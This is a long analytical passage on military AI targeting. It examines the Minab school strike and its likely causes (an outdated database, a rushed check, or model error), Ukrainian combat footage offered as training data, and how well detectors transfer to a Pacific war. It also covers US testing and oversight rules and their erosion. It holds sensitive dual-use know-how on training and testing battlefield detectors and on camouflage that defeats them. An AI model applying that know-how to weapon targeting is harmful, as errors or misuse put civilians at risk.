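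The evidence that the missile was American is strong. The United States was the only country firing Tomahawks in this war. President Trump first blamed Iran, then suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, which it is not known to possess. Turse reported in March that a Pentagon report had found the US military responsible and attributed the strike to a "targeting error". According to Shalev, Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes the admission slightly differently, as a correlation with US strikes on nearby military sites, but neither account explains why the school was targeted.

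Press explanations of the strike come largely from unnamed US officials. According to O'Connor's summary, the reports attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The officials may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell which of them saw the target file, or whether any had a reason to blame the software instead of a colleague.

After an independent investigation, a UN fact-finding mission said in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States committed a war crime at Minab and another at a sports hall in Lamerd (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The Lamerd strike killed 22 people, five of them children, and the United States denies carrying it out. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity for its crackdown on protesters.

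The mission concluded that the Americans aimed at the building in Minab without properly verifying what it was, a failure it called "beyond mere negligence". This amounts to a finding of recklessness, but the mission did not find that anyone knew children were inside. It rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray, which makes a guidance failure of the kind that jamming caused in Ukraine an unlikely explanation.

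The mission has weaker evidence about the cause than about who fired. It wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The passage that Anzalone quotes relies on civil society organisations for the role of outdated intelligence, which they considered the most likely explanation. Their agreement is useful, but they worked from satellite pictures and wreckage, not from the Pentagon's records.

The Pentagon opened its own investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part. In July The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings that month, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October Crust News' *Hegseth Buries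 the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) repeated a Bloomberg story that the investigation report had been nearly finished for months. Advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had reportedly told staff that it would not be released until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest. The report was still unpublished on 26 November.

### An old record, a hurried check or a faulty model

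People who call Minab an AI failure can mean several different things, and each would call for a different repair.

The best-supported explanation is an outdated database. The building had been part of a military compound, and the wall went up at least nine years before the strike. A record written before the wall went up could have been correct at the time. Such an error can happen without machine learning. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners mistook the building for a Yugoslav military agency and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved there.

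A shortage of time may have let the old record through. The two explanations are compatible, because an obsolete entry kills civilians only if the check also fails:

P(strike on an obsolete target) = P(record obsolete) × P(check misses it).

More time would reduce the second factor but not the first. How much it would have helped at Minab depends on what information the reviewers had. Amnesty found the wall on satellite images, so a reviewer with a recent image and a few minutes could have found it too. A wall alone does not prove that a building has become a school, since bases also have internal walls, but it should have prompted someone to ask. A reviewer who had only the old file could have studied it for an hour and still approved the target.

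If the reported "ignored warnings" included one that the building was a school, and nobody acted on it, then the failure was not due to a lack of information or time. The unpublished inquiry presumably addresses this.

The third possibility is that a model introduced the error. A detector might have labelled the school a barracks, or a language model might have summarised the file wrongly. There is no public evidence of either. "Over-reliance on AI" is a different claim, since people can rely too much on software that accurately passes along an old record. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed as programmed. That could be true of the systems used at Minab if nobody had programmed them to check the age of a record.

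Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, makes a version of this argument that seems right. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can make the same mistakes faster. Militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them. One simple feature would hold back any target whose record nobody had checked against a new image in the past year, or whose coordinates fall near a school on a public map. Public maps have gaps, and an enemy could add false schools to them, so a person would still have to decide.

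Nobody has shown that counterinsurgency data played a part in any of this. The database records were about Iran, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were not why they were out of date. The lack of time was a problem of staffing and procedure. The old footage could have contributed only if a model trained on it made an error, and there is no demonstration that this happened.

If anything, the counterinsurgency practice of watching a target before striking it would have helped. A drone watching the building on an ordinary school morning would have recorded more than a hundred children arriving. Surveillance did not always prevent mistakes, as the Kabul strike of 2021 showed, and CENTCOM could not have watched each of 9,000 sites for days. But checking each fixed site once shortly before the war would have taken much less work.

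Minab resembles the problem with counterinsurgency data in one respect. The building's coordinates and outline stayed the same while its use changed, which is a form of concept shift. The change happened over time within one country, without a new war or enemy. An organisation that doesn't notice that its list of buildings is out of date will probably also be slow to notice an outdated model.

### What 13,000 strikes measure

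Commanders describe the campaign as a success and give the software some of the credit. Cooper said AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that his forces had met their military objectives in less than forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said threat intelligence used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit and now took two or three seconds.

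Conley's claim is more persuasive. An aircraft flying at 800 km/h covers more than 260 km in 20 minutes, so a warning about a missile battery could easily arrive after the aircraft had passed it. In three seconds, the aircraft covers less than 700 metres. Conley's claim is also about a specific delay that the Air Force can measure, although Brennan's account includes no count of the aircraft saved.

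Cooper's "seconds" are harder to interpret because he was talking about processes in general. Software can merge reports in seconds while people still take an hour to decide, or people can decide faster too, in which case some of the time saved was previously spent checking. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

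Critics object to the measure itself. Feldstein argues that the systems serve to produce as many targets as possible and don't address whether more strikes bring victory, and that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, concluded in June that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed again, even with AI.

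Cooper and his critics can both be partly right, because they are judging different things. Cooper's objective was to degrade Iran's forces, and 13,000 strikes must have destroyed a great deal. The critics are asking whether Iran gave in, and in November it hadn't. But the later fighting also counts against a strong reading of Cooper's claim, because the missile, drone and radar sites that US forces struck in June were similar to those they had been bombing since February. Either these sites had survived, or Iran had repaired or replaced them, or nobody had known about them.

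The strike count of 13,000 gives neither precision nor recall, the two measures used to grade a detector. Precision here would be the share of struck targets that were what the planners believed. Recall would be the share of Iran's missiles, launchers and command posts that the strikes reached. The figure also may not be a count of separate places, because planners can treat an air base as one target or as dozens.

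In July, according to Axios's sources, Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". A commander could present this as proof of efficiency, but it could also mean that recall was poor, since Iran kept firing weapons that evidently were not on the list or were back in use after being hit. Working through a list faster exhausts it sooner, and the hard part then is finding targets that nobody has recorded. AI didn't create this problem, since O'Connor recalls that Curtis LeMay in Korea and Donald Rumsfeld in Afghanistan made similar remarks about running out of targets.

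It would be unfair to blame Maven for the failure to win, because no targeting system could have predicted whether bombing would make Iran reopen the strait. A fair test of the software is whether the same forces would have hit fewer correct targets or more wrong ones without it. Nobody has published the numbers needed for that comparison. The Minab toll alone is not enough, because staffs using older methods also made terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, working without AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, an error investigators blamed on overwhelmed personnel.

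### How close Iran comes to a peer

Unlike the Taliban, Iran has a navy, a missile force and an air defence network, which matters to the critics' argument. It shot down enough Reaper drones to alarm the US Air Force, and it could also hit American bases. But the aircraft on CENTCOM's list for the first 13 days include the B-52, a 1950s bomber, and the A-10, a slow attack jet that would soon be shot down near modern Chinese or Russian defences. Some of these may have fired from a distance or attacked boats near the coast, but commanders would be unlikely to send the same mix of aircraft against China.

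The Americans had working satellites and data centres at home that the enemy could not reach, as they did when they supported Ukraine. They also chose when to start the campaign, after years of collecting intelligence on Iran. The campaign therefore falls between the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the peer war that planners fear, and in communications and computing it was probably much closer to Iraq and Afghanistan.

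A success in Iran is therefore weak evidence about China. The campaign showed that the workflow can handle 1,000 targets a day, more than any counterinsurgency required, but not that it would keep working without the satellites and links that feed it. The campaign also does not test the old models, because that would require detection rates on Iranian equipment before and after any retraining, and CENTCOM has released none.

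A failure in Iran could be stronger evidence if its cause, such as outdated records, would also be present in a war with a peer. China has far more military sites than Iran and builds quickly, so more sites on any list will have changed since they were last checked. Once a war began, China could also make new images harder to get. The records are therefore best checked before the first strike, while the satellites still work and there is less time pressure.

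## Ukrainian combat footage as replacement training data

A model trained on the wrong war needs new examples, whereas analysts can check an old target list against new satellite images. Ukraine is the obvious source, because drones there have filmed two large armies fighting each other since 2022. The Ukrainian government and at least one American company now offer collections of this footage to allied militaries and their suppliers. The collections fill some of the worst gaps in the video from Iraq and Afghanistan, though they all come from a single war.

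### The collections on offer

In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia that labels data for the US government, announced a collection of more than half a million hours of drone video from Ukraine. According to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’*, the video comes with labels for aerial object detection, vehicle classification and activity on the ground. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, did not say where the footage came from or who is buying it. Enabled Intelligence also holds the government labelling contract that supports Project Maven, so the video could easily be used to train Maven's models.

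At half a million hours, the new collection of Ukrainian footage is smaller than US Central Command's total for 2017 alone, so its value lies in what it shows rather than in its size.

Ukraine's defence ministry runs Avengers Labs, a platform where approved companies train models on about five million labelled frames. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to follow the battle, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Applicants must have no Russian owners, managers or businesses and be under no sanctions. A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, specialises in aerial targets, especially the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. The Dataroom runs on Palantir's software and is open only to developers with a security clearance, according to Digital State's *Ukraine launches Brave1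 Dataroom with Palantir to train AI models*. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* puts the number of Ukrainian companies with access at more than 100.

| | Enabled Intelligence | Avengers Labs | Brave1 Dataroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | More than 500,000 hours of video | About 5 million labelled frames | No figure given |
| Sensors | Drone cameras, some of them thermal | Daylight cameras and infrared sensors | Visual and thermal cameras |
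| Labels | Aerial object detection, vehicle types, ground activity | Tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry, drones | Aerial targets |
| Users | Approved users in the US, Ukraine and NATO countries | Vetted Ukrainian companies and partner countries | Ukrainian developers with a clearance |

Ukraine opened its battlefield data to allies in March 2026 (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, 2026). *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports agreements with Germany in April and Britain on 24 August. Officials nevertheless call Britain the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) explains that Ukraine had shared training data before but had never let another country use the platform itself.

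The British terms are fairly strict. Ukraine removes identifying details and delays releasing the data to protect troops who are still fighting. Companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the frames. The British defence ministry has invited proposals from up to a dozen companies. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain is considering the data for decision support and target identification. The first product, a more modest one, turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that detects intruders at a British base, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*.

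These terms make the data less useful. Participants at a conference described in CSET's *The Future of Drones in Ukraine* said drones that had worked three months earlier might no longer be relevant at the front. If targets change nearly as fast, a long delay would remove much of the data's value. The ban on downloads also makes it harder for a company to combine the frames with its own secret images, for example of Chinese equipment.

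### How much five million frames can teach

Five million frames is 500 times the 10,000 labelled images that a single Maven algorithm might need, but at 30 frames a second it would be only 46 hours of continuous video. The ministry presumably picked frames from much longer recordings, which is sensible because consecutive frames show practically the same thing.

Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* quotes the defence minister as saying that the frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much independent information they contain. If there are *n* frames, *m* of them from each flight, and ρ measures how alike the frames from one flight are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), they are worth about

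*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent frames. With 50,000 flights, 100 frames from each and ρ = 0.5, all invented but plausible, five million frames are worth about 99,000. Labelling more frames from the same flights could never raise this above 100,000, so the ministry is right to keep adding new material. But every new flight still takes place in the same war.

### What the older video lacks

A Reaper filmed an Afghan village from high up, so a parked truck stayed about the same size on the screen for hours. A small attack drone flies low and straight at its target, which grows quickly in the picture, and Reaper video contains hardly any sequences like this. With a 90-degree lens and a picture 1,280 pixels wide, a seven-metre tank spans about 9 pixels from 500 metres away and about 90 from 50 metres. At 20 metres a second, the drone covers that distance in about 23 seconds, and its detector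 has to recognise the tank at every size in between.

People also behave differently when they know a drone is after them. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* mentions a soldier jumping and a driver swerving to avoid a drone. Many of the people Reapers filmed had no idea anyone was watching. Troops in Ukraine spend much of their time in dugouts, under trees or beneath nets, so a detector must often recognize a person or vehicle when only part of it is visible.

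The Ukrainian front also has many wrecks, which Maven's models mistook for working tanks in 2022. Debris can cause errors in Russian software too. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. Training on footage of wrecks could help prevent such mistakes, but only if the labels distinguish wrecks from working vehicles. The target types that the ministry lists for Avengers Labs do not include wrecks or decoys. If labellers marked a burnt-out tank simply as "tank", training on it would reinforce the error that Maven's models made.

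According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), the ministry says the software on its long-range drones can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. Heat can help distinguish a tank with a warm engine from a plywood decoy, but it is less useful when the real tank has been parked all night. The report gives no error rate.

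Jamming affects a small drone's video as well as its navigation. The video often breaks up into static near a jammer, and training a detector on clean video does not prepare it for such frames. Combat footage should contain many of them, but it probably underrepresents them because a drone that loses its link completely sends back nothing to record.

### Camouflage and missing labels

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. In March 2026 he said that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because they are still camouflaged, according to Air Force Times. He gave no count to support this estimate. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

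The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine gives a higher figure, saying that a detection system trained on the Avengers data finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time, by day and night, and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. The ministry does not describe the test or give the number of false detections, so its 70% claim covers recall but not precision.

The two figures describe different software doing different jobs, so they need not agree. They could also both be true of the same software. To count the targets that a detector missed, testers have to know where the targets were, and they usually learn this from people who have looked at the video. Suppose those people can see a share *v* of the real targets, and the software finds 70% of what they see and nothing else. It then finds

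0.7 × *v*

of the targets that are really there. This is less than half whenever people can see fewer than 71% of them.

Hidden targets cause a worse problem in training. A labeller who cannot see a well-camouflaged howitzer in the video draws no box around it. If the model marks the howitzer anyway, the training program counts that as an error and adjusts the model to stop doing it. Large amounts of such footage could therefore train a detector to ignore well-camouflaged weapons. Engineers could add some of the missing labels to earlier frames after a gun fires and reveals its position. Ukraine has enough other sources of information to do this, but the ministry does not say whether it does.

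Russia keeps changing its camouflage too. Radio Svoboda describes a "zebra" pattern meant to confuse Ukrainian drones, and quotes the view that a drone will be less effective against a pattern missing from its database. Training on a few thousand new frames could probably fix that until Russian crews changed the pattern again. Russia is also building its own collection of combat data. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), from Russian state media, says more than 40 organisations have joined a defence ministry platform that gives drone developers this data. Russian engineers could use it to train detectors, then test camouflage against them before deploying it at the front.

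### The missing measurement

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that real data "significantly improves" target recognition, but it does not say how much more accurate a model becomes after training on this footage. The British government and Enabled Intelligence give no figure either. The ministry's 70% is a score after training, and it gives no earlier score for comparison. Maven's retraining for Ukraine in 2022 suggests that new images can help a great deal, but those were satellite images.

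CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The rate rises because the drone no longer depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam, or on constant control by a skilled pilot. The improvement is therefore not evidence about the value of training data, although it could easily be mistaken for it.

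### From a static front to the Pacific

The argument against the Iraq and Afghanistan data also applies to the Ukrainian footage. The front in Ukraine has been largely static for years, most of the fighting is on land, and most of the drones that film it operate fairly close to the front. In a war over Taiwan, much of the fighting would involve ships, aircraft and long-range missiles, across a strait about 130 km wide at its narrowest.

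The ministry's list of targets in Avengers Labs includes no ships or crewed aircraft. Ukraine has hit Russian warships with sea drones, so some naval footage exists, but it is evidently not a large part of the collection. Reweighting the data cannot make up for objects that are absent from it. Ukraine also has no jungle, the terrain where Maven's models failed in the Philippines, so Kant overstates the coverage when he tells DefenseScoop that buyers get "every terrain type".

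A static front also makes it unusually easy to tell which side a vehicle belongs to. Both armies use Soviet-designed tanks, but a tank ten kilometres behind the Russian line is almost certainly Russian, and most civilians there have left, so the software only has to find the vehicle. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* calls the collection a dataset of Russian military targets, so some objects may be labelled "enemy" when nothing in their appearance shows it. In the Taiwan Strait, position would be a much less reliable guide, because warships would share the water with tankers, ferries, fishing boats and militia vessels.

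Some of the data would still be useful, because Chinese tanks look broadly like Soviet ones and static on a video link looks much the same anywhere. Camouflage might also matter less at sea. Matviyuk considers autonomous targeting effective in massive offensives against uncamouflaged targets. A force defending Taiwan would not be on the offensive, but the ships it fired at would have little cover while crossing open water.

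Whether Ukrainian footage represents a Pacific war any better than Afghan footage represented the war in Ukraine therefore depends on the task. Ukrainian footage is probably little better than Afghan footage for recognising ships, but it may be the best data anyone has for guiding a small drone through jamming to an armoured vehicle on a beach.

### Lessons from other people's wars

Armies have often studied wars they were not fighting in. George McClellan, later a Union general, went to Crimea in 1855 to see what the US Army could use. Gentile (2023), a retired colonel and historian writing in the Army War College's *War Room*, thinks it makes perfect sense to study Ukraine in the same way. But he wants the Army to drop the word "learned" from "lessons learned", because an insight from one war may not suit another army's training and strategy.

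Gentile's example is the Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual, which told officers to expect, in any situation, an active minority on each side and a passive majority between them. He doubts that this described Baghdad that year, at the height of a civil war between Sunnis and Shia.

Gentile was writing about doctrine and does not mention AI, but his warning probably applies even more strongly to software. Unlike an officer reading about Ukraine, a training program cannot decide that a finding holds only there, so the model can learn any pattern in the footage that reduces its errors. People have to reject the patterns that hold only in Ukraine, either when they choose the footage or when they test the model.

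Gentile's own essay shows how hard it is to draw the right insight. In late 2023, he concluded from Ukraine that the offensive was still the dominant form of war, since Ukraine could only expel the Russian army by attacking it. Ukraine may have needed to attack, but a planner who took his conclusion as a forecast would have expected a much more mobile war than the one that followed.

### Simulation, exercises and peacetime observation

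A military preparing for war in the Pacific has three other sources of training data.

| Source | Gap it fills | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Rare or future events, such as a destroyer on fire, with exact labels | Whatever the designer did not imagine about the enemy |
| Exercises | Real sensors and weather, with known positions even for hidden vehicles | Enemy equipment, real damage, and an enemy free to do anything to win |
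| Peacetime observation | Actual Chinese ships, aircraft and bases | Damage, and the deception and tactics that China saves for war |

Simulation is the cheapest way to get large numbers of examples. A designer can put a burning destroyer in any sea and any light, and the program records exactly which pixels belong to the ship. But the designer must also decide how often ships burn, which way their captains turn and what decoys they use. A model trained on the result learns those assumptions as facts about China, and testing it on more simulated data cannot reveal which are wrong. In 2021, for example, hardly any designer would have simulated Russian tanks under the welded metal sheds that crews began building in 2024 to protect against drones.

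CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* argues that anyone who wants credible autonomous weapons must train them in real war conditions. This is too strong for the parts of the problem that depend on physics. A simulator can roughly reproduce how a steel hull looks at dusk, for example, but the enemy's behaviour is much harder to simulate.

Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, warn that a heavily optimised command system may fail to recognise an unexpected event and still recommend decisions quickly. They want designers to expose such systems to deliberate shocks, partly through simulated scenarios, so that the systems improve. This should make a model less brittle, but the shocks can only include events that someone has thought of, and the most dangerous event may not be among them.

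Exercises can provide reliable labels for hidden targets, which Ukrainian footage mostly cannot. The organisers can put a GPS tracker on every vehicle, later label the ones that no analyst could see under camouflage nets, and measure what share of these hidden vehicles a detector misses. The British Army, in a passage about an allied exercise quoted by The Canary (2026), says AI needs thousands of images before it can reliably tell friendly forces from enemy ones. An exercise can produce thousands of images in a few days, but they tend to show the same few dozen vehicles, often the host army's own, on the same training ground. Safety rules also limit what the pretend enemy can do.

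Observation is the only source of data on the Chinese forces themselves. The Pentagon has been collecting images of Chinese vessels since 2023, and these images fill the largest gap in the Ukrainian data. But China has some control over what others see, because militaries reserve certain radar settings and tactics for war so that nobody can record them in advance. China's exercises around Taiwan probably show more than ships in port do, since the ships sail in formation and work with aircraft, but their commanders know they are being watched.

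These sources have different gaps, so it makes sense to combine them. Engineers could add simulated fire and smoke to real pictures of Chinese destroyers, use exercises to find out how many hidden vehicles a detector misses, and use Ukrainian footage to prepare the detector for jammed video. They would still not know how Chinese commanders would fight, and the commanders may not know either, because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

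## Testing an inherited model before using it in a different war

Commanders usually have to decide whether to use an inherited model in a different war before anyone has good data from that war. Footage from Ukraine, simulations and exercises reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. Testers can estimate how much remains if they know which conditions the old tests covered and which the new war will bring.

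### The CSET proposals

The CSET study *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) advises commanders to ask what a decision-support system was designed to do and whether its training data resemble the setting where they want to use it. Its examples are mostly civilian. Software that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A program that learned to spot flooded buildings in pictures of Houston might do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Operators can't always see that performance has dropped, so the study recommends that testers find out beforehand where a system works and tell its users.

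They also want commanders to approve a system for a particular time, place and context, and to withdraw approval when conditions change. The US Navy already restricts its Close-In Weapon System this way. The rapid-firing gun, which protects ships from missiles, can fire without a human command, but crews enable that mode only under strict conditions. A similar rule for a vehicle detector might allow its use in open country in clear weather and forbid it in snow until someone had tested it in those conditions.

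Another proposal would have leaders regularly certify each unit's ability to use the software and would require operators involved in lethal operations to pass an exam. Certifying the unit as well as the model makes sense because a detector that is safe with a careful staff can be dangerous with a staff that approves every detection. Probasco and colleagues want these checks to be frequent or even continuous, with units logging how they use the system and sharing its results with data scientists and testers.

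Logs alone won't be enough to recertify a unit properly, though. They record what the software recommended and what people did, but not whether the object in the picture really was a rocket launcher. Somebody would have to pick a random sample of the unit's decisions and check what each object actually was, for example from later satellite images.

Incident reports have a similar weakness, since people can report only the errors they notice. The researchers want a "Responsible AI officer" in each unit to record flaws and harm, much as safety officers report accidents, and a central collection of reports that developers and other users can search. This would help with errors such as a school on a target list, but when a detector misses a camouflaged howitzer, there may be no incident for anyone to report. Congress has taken up the idea. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI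 Print*, a draft of part of next year's defence bill, includes an AI incident reporting programme. A Senate committee's text would also cover near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### What US rules require

The main American rule on such testing is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Under the manual, the data used to train and test a model "should be operationally representative". Testers must also keep an independent test set that the developers never see and that includes some examples unlike the training data.

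This is much better than testing on held-back old footage, which can hide a fall in accuracy. The manual also suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and how closely they match the place where troops will use the system. Testers need both measurements because pictures of Norwegian snow, for example, would differ greatly from Afghan footage, but testing on them would show little about how a detector would perform in Taiwan.

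The testing requirements continue after troops receive the system. Programme managers must set criteria for when to retest it, and testers must help detect data drift and support ways to return to an earlier version of the model. Testers must also check whether users can predict the system's behaviour and notice when it behaves strangely. Moving a detector from Afghanistan to the Pacific should therefore trigger new tests.

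But the manual leaves some large gaps. The independent test set draws on existing scenarios, so it is only as representative as the planners' expectations. It may also consist entirely of synthetic data. The manual excludes generative AI until testing procedures for it mature, so it did not cover the language model that CENTCOM used with Maven during the Iran campaign.

A separate Department of Defense rule, Directive 3000.09, requires evidence that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons perform well "under realistic conditions". It generally doesn't cover software that only advises a person. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that such software has escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly assume it preserves human judgement, when people under time pressure can hardly verify its recommendations. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole chain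 from detection to strike as a weapon system. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

### Changes to testing and AI policy in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon now has far fewer people to enforce these rules. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its operational test office, DOT&E, to cut staff and drop any work that the law does not require. DOT&E had reported in 2008 on the risk that Excalibur would fail under jamming.

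GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditing agency, reports that some of the remaining staff had to oversee programmes in fields they did not know. They warned that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Sources differ on the size of the cut. GAO's breakdown by office adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the cut, while Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126, of which 106 were filled. Both give 30 afterwards, and the number had risen to 45 by January 2026. The office's list of programmes to oversee shrank from 265 to 173, partly because of staffing.

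Hegseth called the lost functions redundant and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. GAO accepts that the changes streamlined some processes. The staff's warnings are about risk and do not show that any particular weapon has failed, but a smaller office will probably find fewer problems. Many newer programmes also use the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and early fielding. The testing manual applies to these programmes, but they fall outside the test office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

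AI policy has moved in the same direction. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a strategy that lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. The strategy calls for the newest commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot waive operational testing of major programmes, because federal law requires it. Much of the manual's detail on test data and drift is only department policy, so the board could probably waive it, but that does not mean it has.

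The strategy also counts "combat-proven operational data from two decades of military and intelligence operations" among America's advantages. Much of that data must come from counterinsurgency, and the unclassified text does not discuss how well the data would suit a war with China.

Other measures may lead to more testing, but mostly later. Bloomberg (2026) reported on a memo of 9 March that would make the Maven Smart System a formal programme, partly to enable rigorous testing standards. By then, US forces had been using the system against Iran for more than a week. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a new team that must write performance standards and testing procedures for AI across the department. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2027 as the deadline for this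 framework, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* gives 2028 as the deadline for assessing major systems. Because new models are due within 30 days of release, troops could use several generations of them before the framework exists.

NSPM-11 names assurance, meaning work to make AI reliable and controllable, as one of its four pillars. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that it assigns this work to no office and directs no money to it. By February 2026 the Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The office overseeing their responsible use had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*), so the unit-level officers CSET proposes would have few people to report to.

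GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected projects are too few to represent all 378 projects, but without monitoring, nobody would know when to test a system again.

### Estimating accuracy when conditions change

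Testers have a standard way to estimate how a model will perform when the mix of conditions changes, called reweighting. They measure accuracy separately in each condition, then average the results according to the mix they expect in the new war:

expected accuracy = Σ *q*ₖ × *a*ₖ

where *a*ₖ is the model's accuracy in condition *k* and *q*ₖ is the share of new cases that will come from that condition.

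Suppose a model names the type of vehicle in a picture, and is right 90% of the time on open ground and 70% of the time in towns. All the numbers in this example are invented. In the old war, 80% of the pictures showed open ground and 20% showed towns, so overall accuracy was

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.

If the new war reversed the mix, with 80% of the pictures from towns, accuracy would fall to 74%. The model would be no less accurate on either kind of picture, but more of the pictures would be of the harder kind.

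Now suppose that 20% of the pictures in the new war show open ground, 30% show towns, and 50% show conditions that nobody recorded in the old war, such as ships or jungle. If *u* is the unknown accuracy in those conditions, overall accuracy is

0.2 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.5 × *u* = 39% + 0.5*u*.

Since *u* could be anything from 0 to 100%, overall accuracy could be between 39% and 89%. That range includes the old score of 86%, as well as scores below 50%. Further testing on open ground and in towns would not narrow the range. An engineer who averaged only the recorded conditions would report 78%, and would be assuming that the unrecorded ones are equally easy.

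The range shrinks quickly once testers have some examples from the missing half. If they label a random sample of 100 and the model gets 60 right, *u* is about 60%, give or take ten points. Overall accuracy is then about 69%, give or take five points. A random sample is hard to get because the first pictures from a war tend to show whatever is easiest to photograph, like the stalled Russian column near Kyiv.

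Reweighting also assumes that accuracy within each condition stays the same. It corrects only for a change in the mix of inputs, which is one type of distribution shift. A low-rise Afghan town and a district of Taipei after weeks of shelling both count as "towns", but a model could do much worse in the second. If accuracy fell to 80% on open ground and 50% in towns, the overall range would be 31% to 81%, so even the original lower limit of 39% would have been too high. Testers should therefore label some new pictures from familiar conditions too.

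Testers could also use narrower categories, but the testing soon becomes impractical. Five kinds of terrain, four of weather and three of sensor, each with and without jamming, make 120 combinations. Testing each combination on 100 labelled pictures would take 12,000 in total, more than Maven might need to train an algorithm.

### Use as is, restrict or retrain

A commander with the model in the example could use it everywhere, use it only in conditions where testers have measured its performance, or have engineers retrain it.

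| | Use as is | Restrict | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures the model handles | 100% | 50% | Up to 100%, after a delay |
| Accuracy on those pictures | 39% to 89% | 78%, if the old scores still hold | Unknown until testers measure it |
| Work left for human analysts | Checking results | Half the pictures, plus checking | Probably half the pictures until the new model is ready |
| Likely cause of failure | The new conditions are hard | Users miss a change in conditions | Too few new examples |

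Using the model as is can be reasonable when mistakes do little harm, for instance if it is only used to choose which pictures an analyst looks at first. It would be reckless if the output went almost directly to a missile battery.

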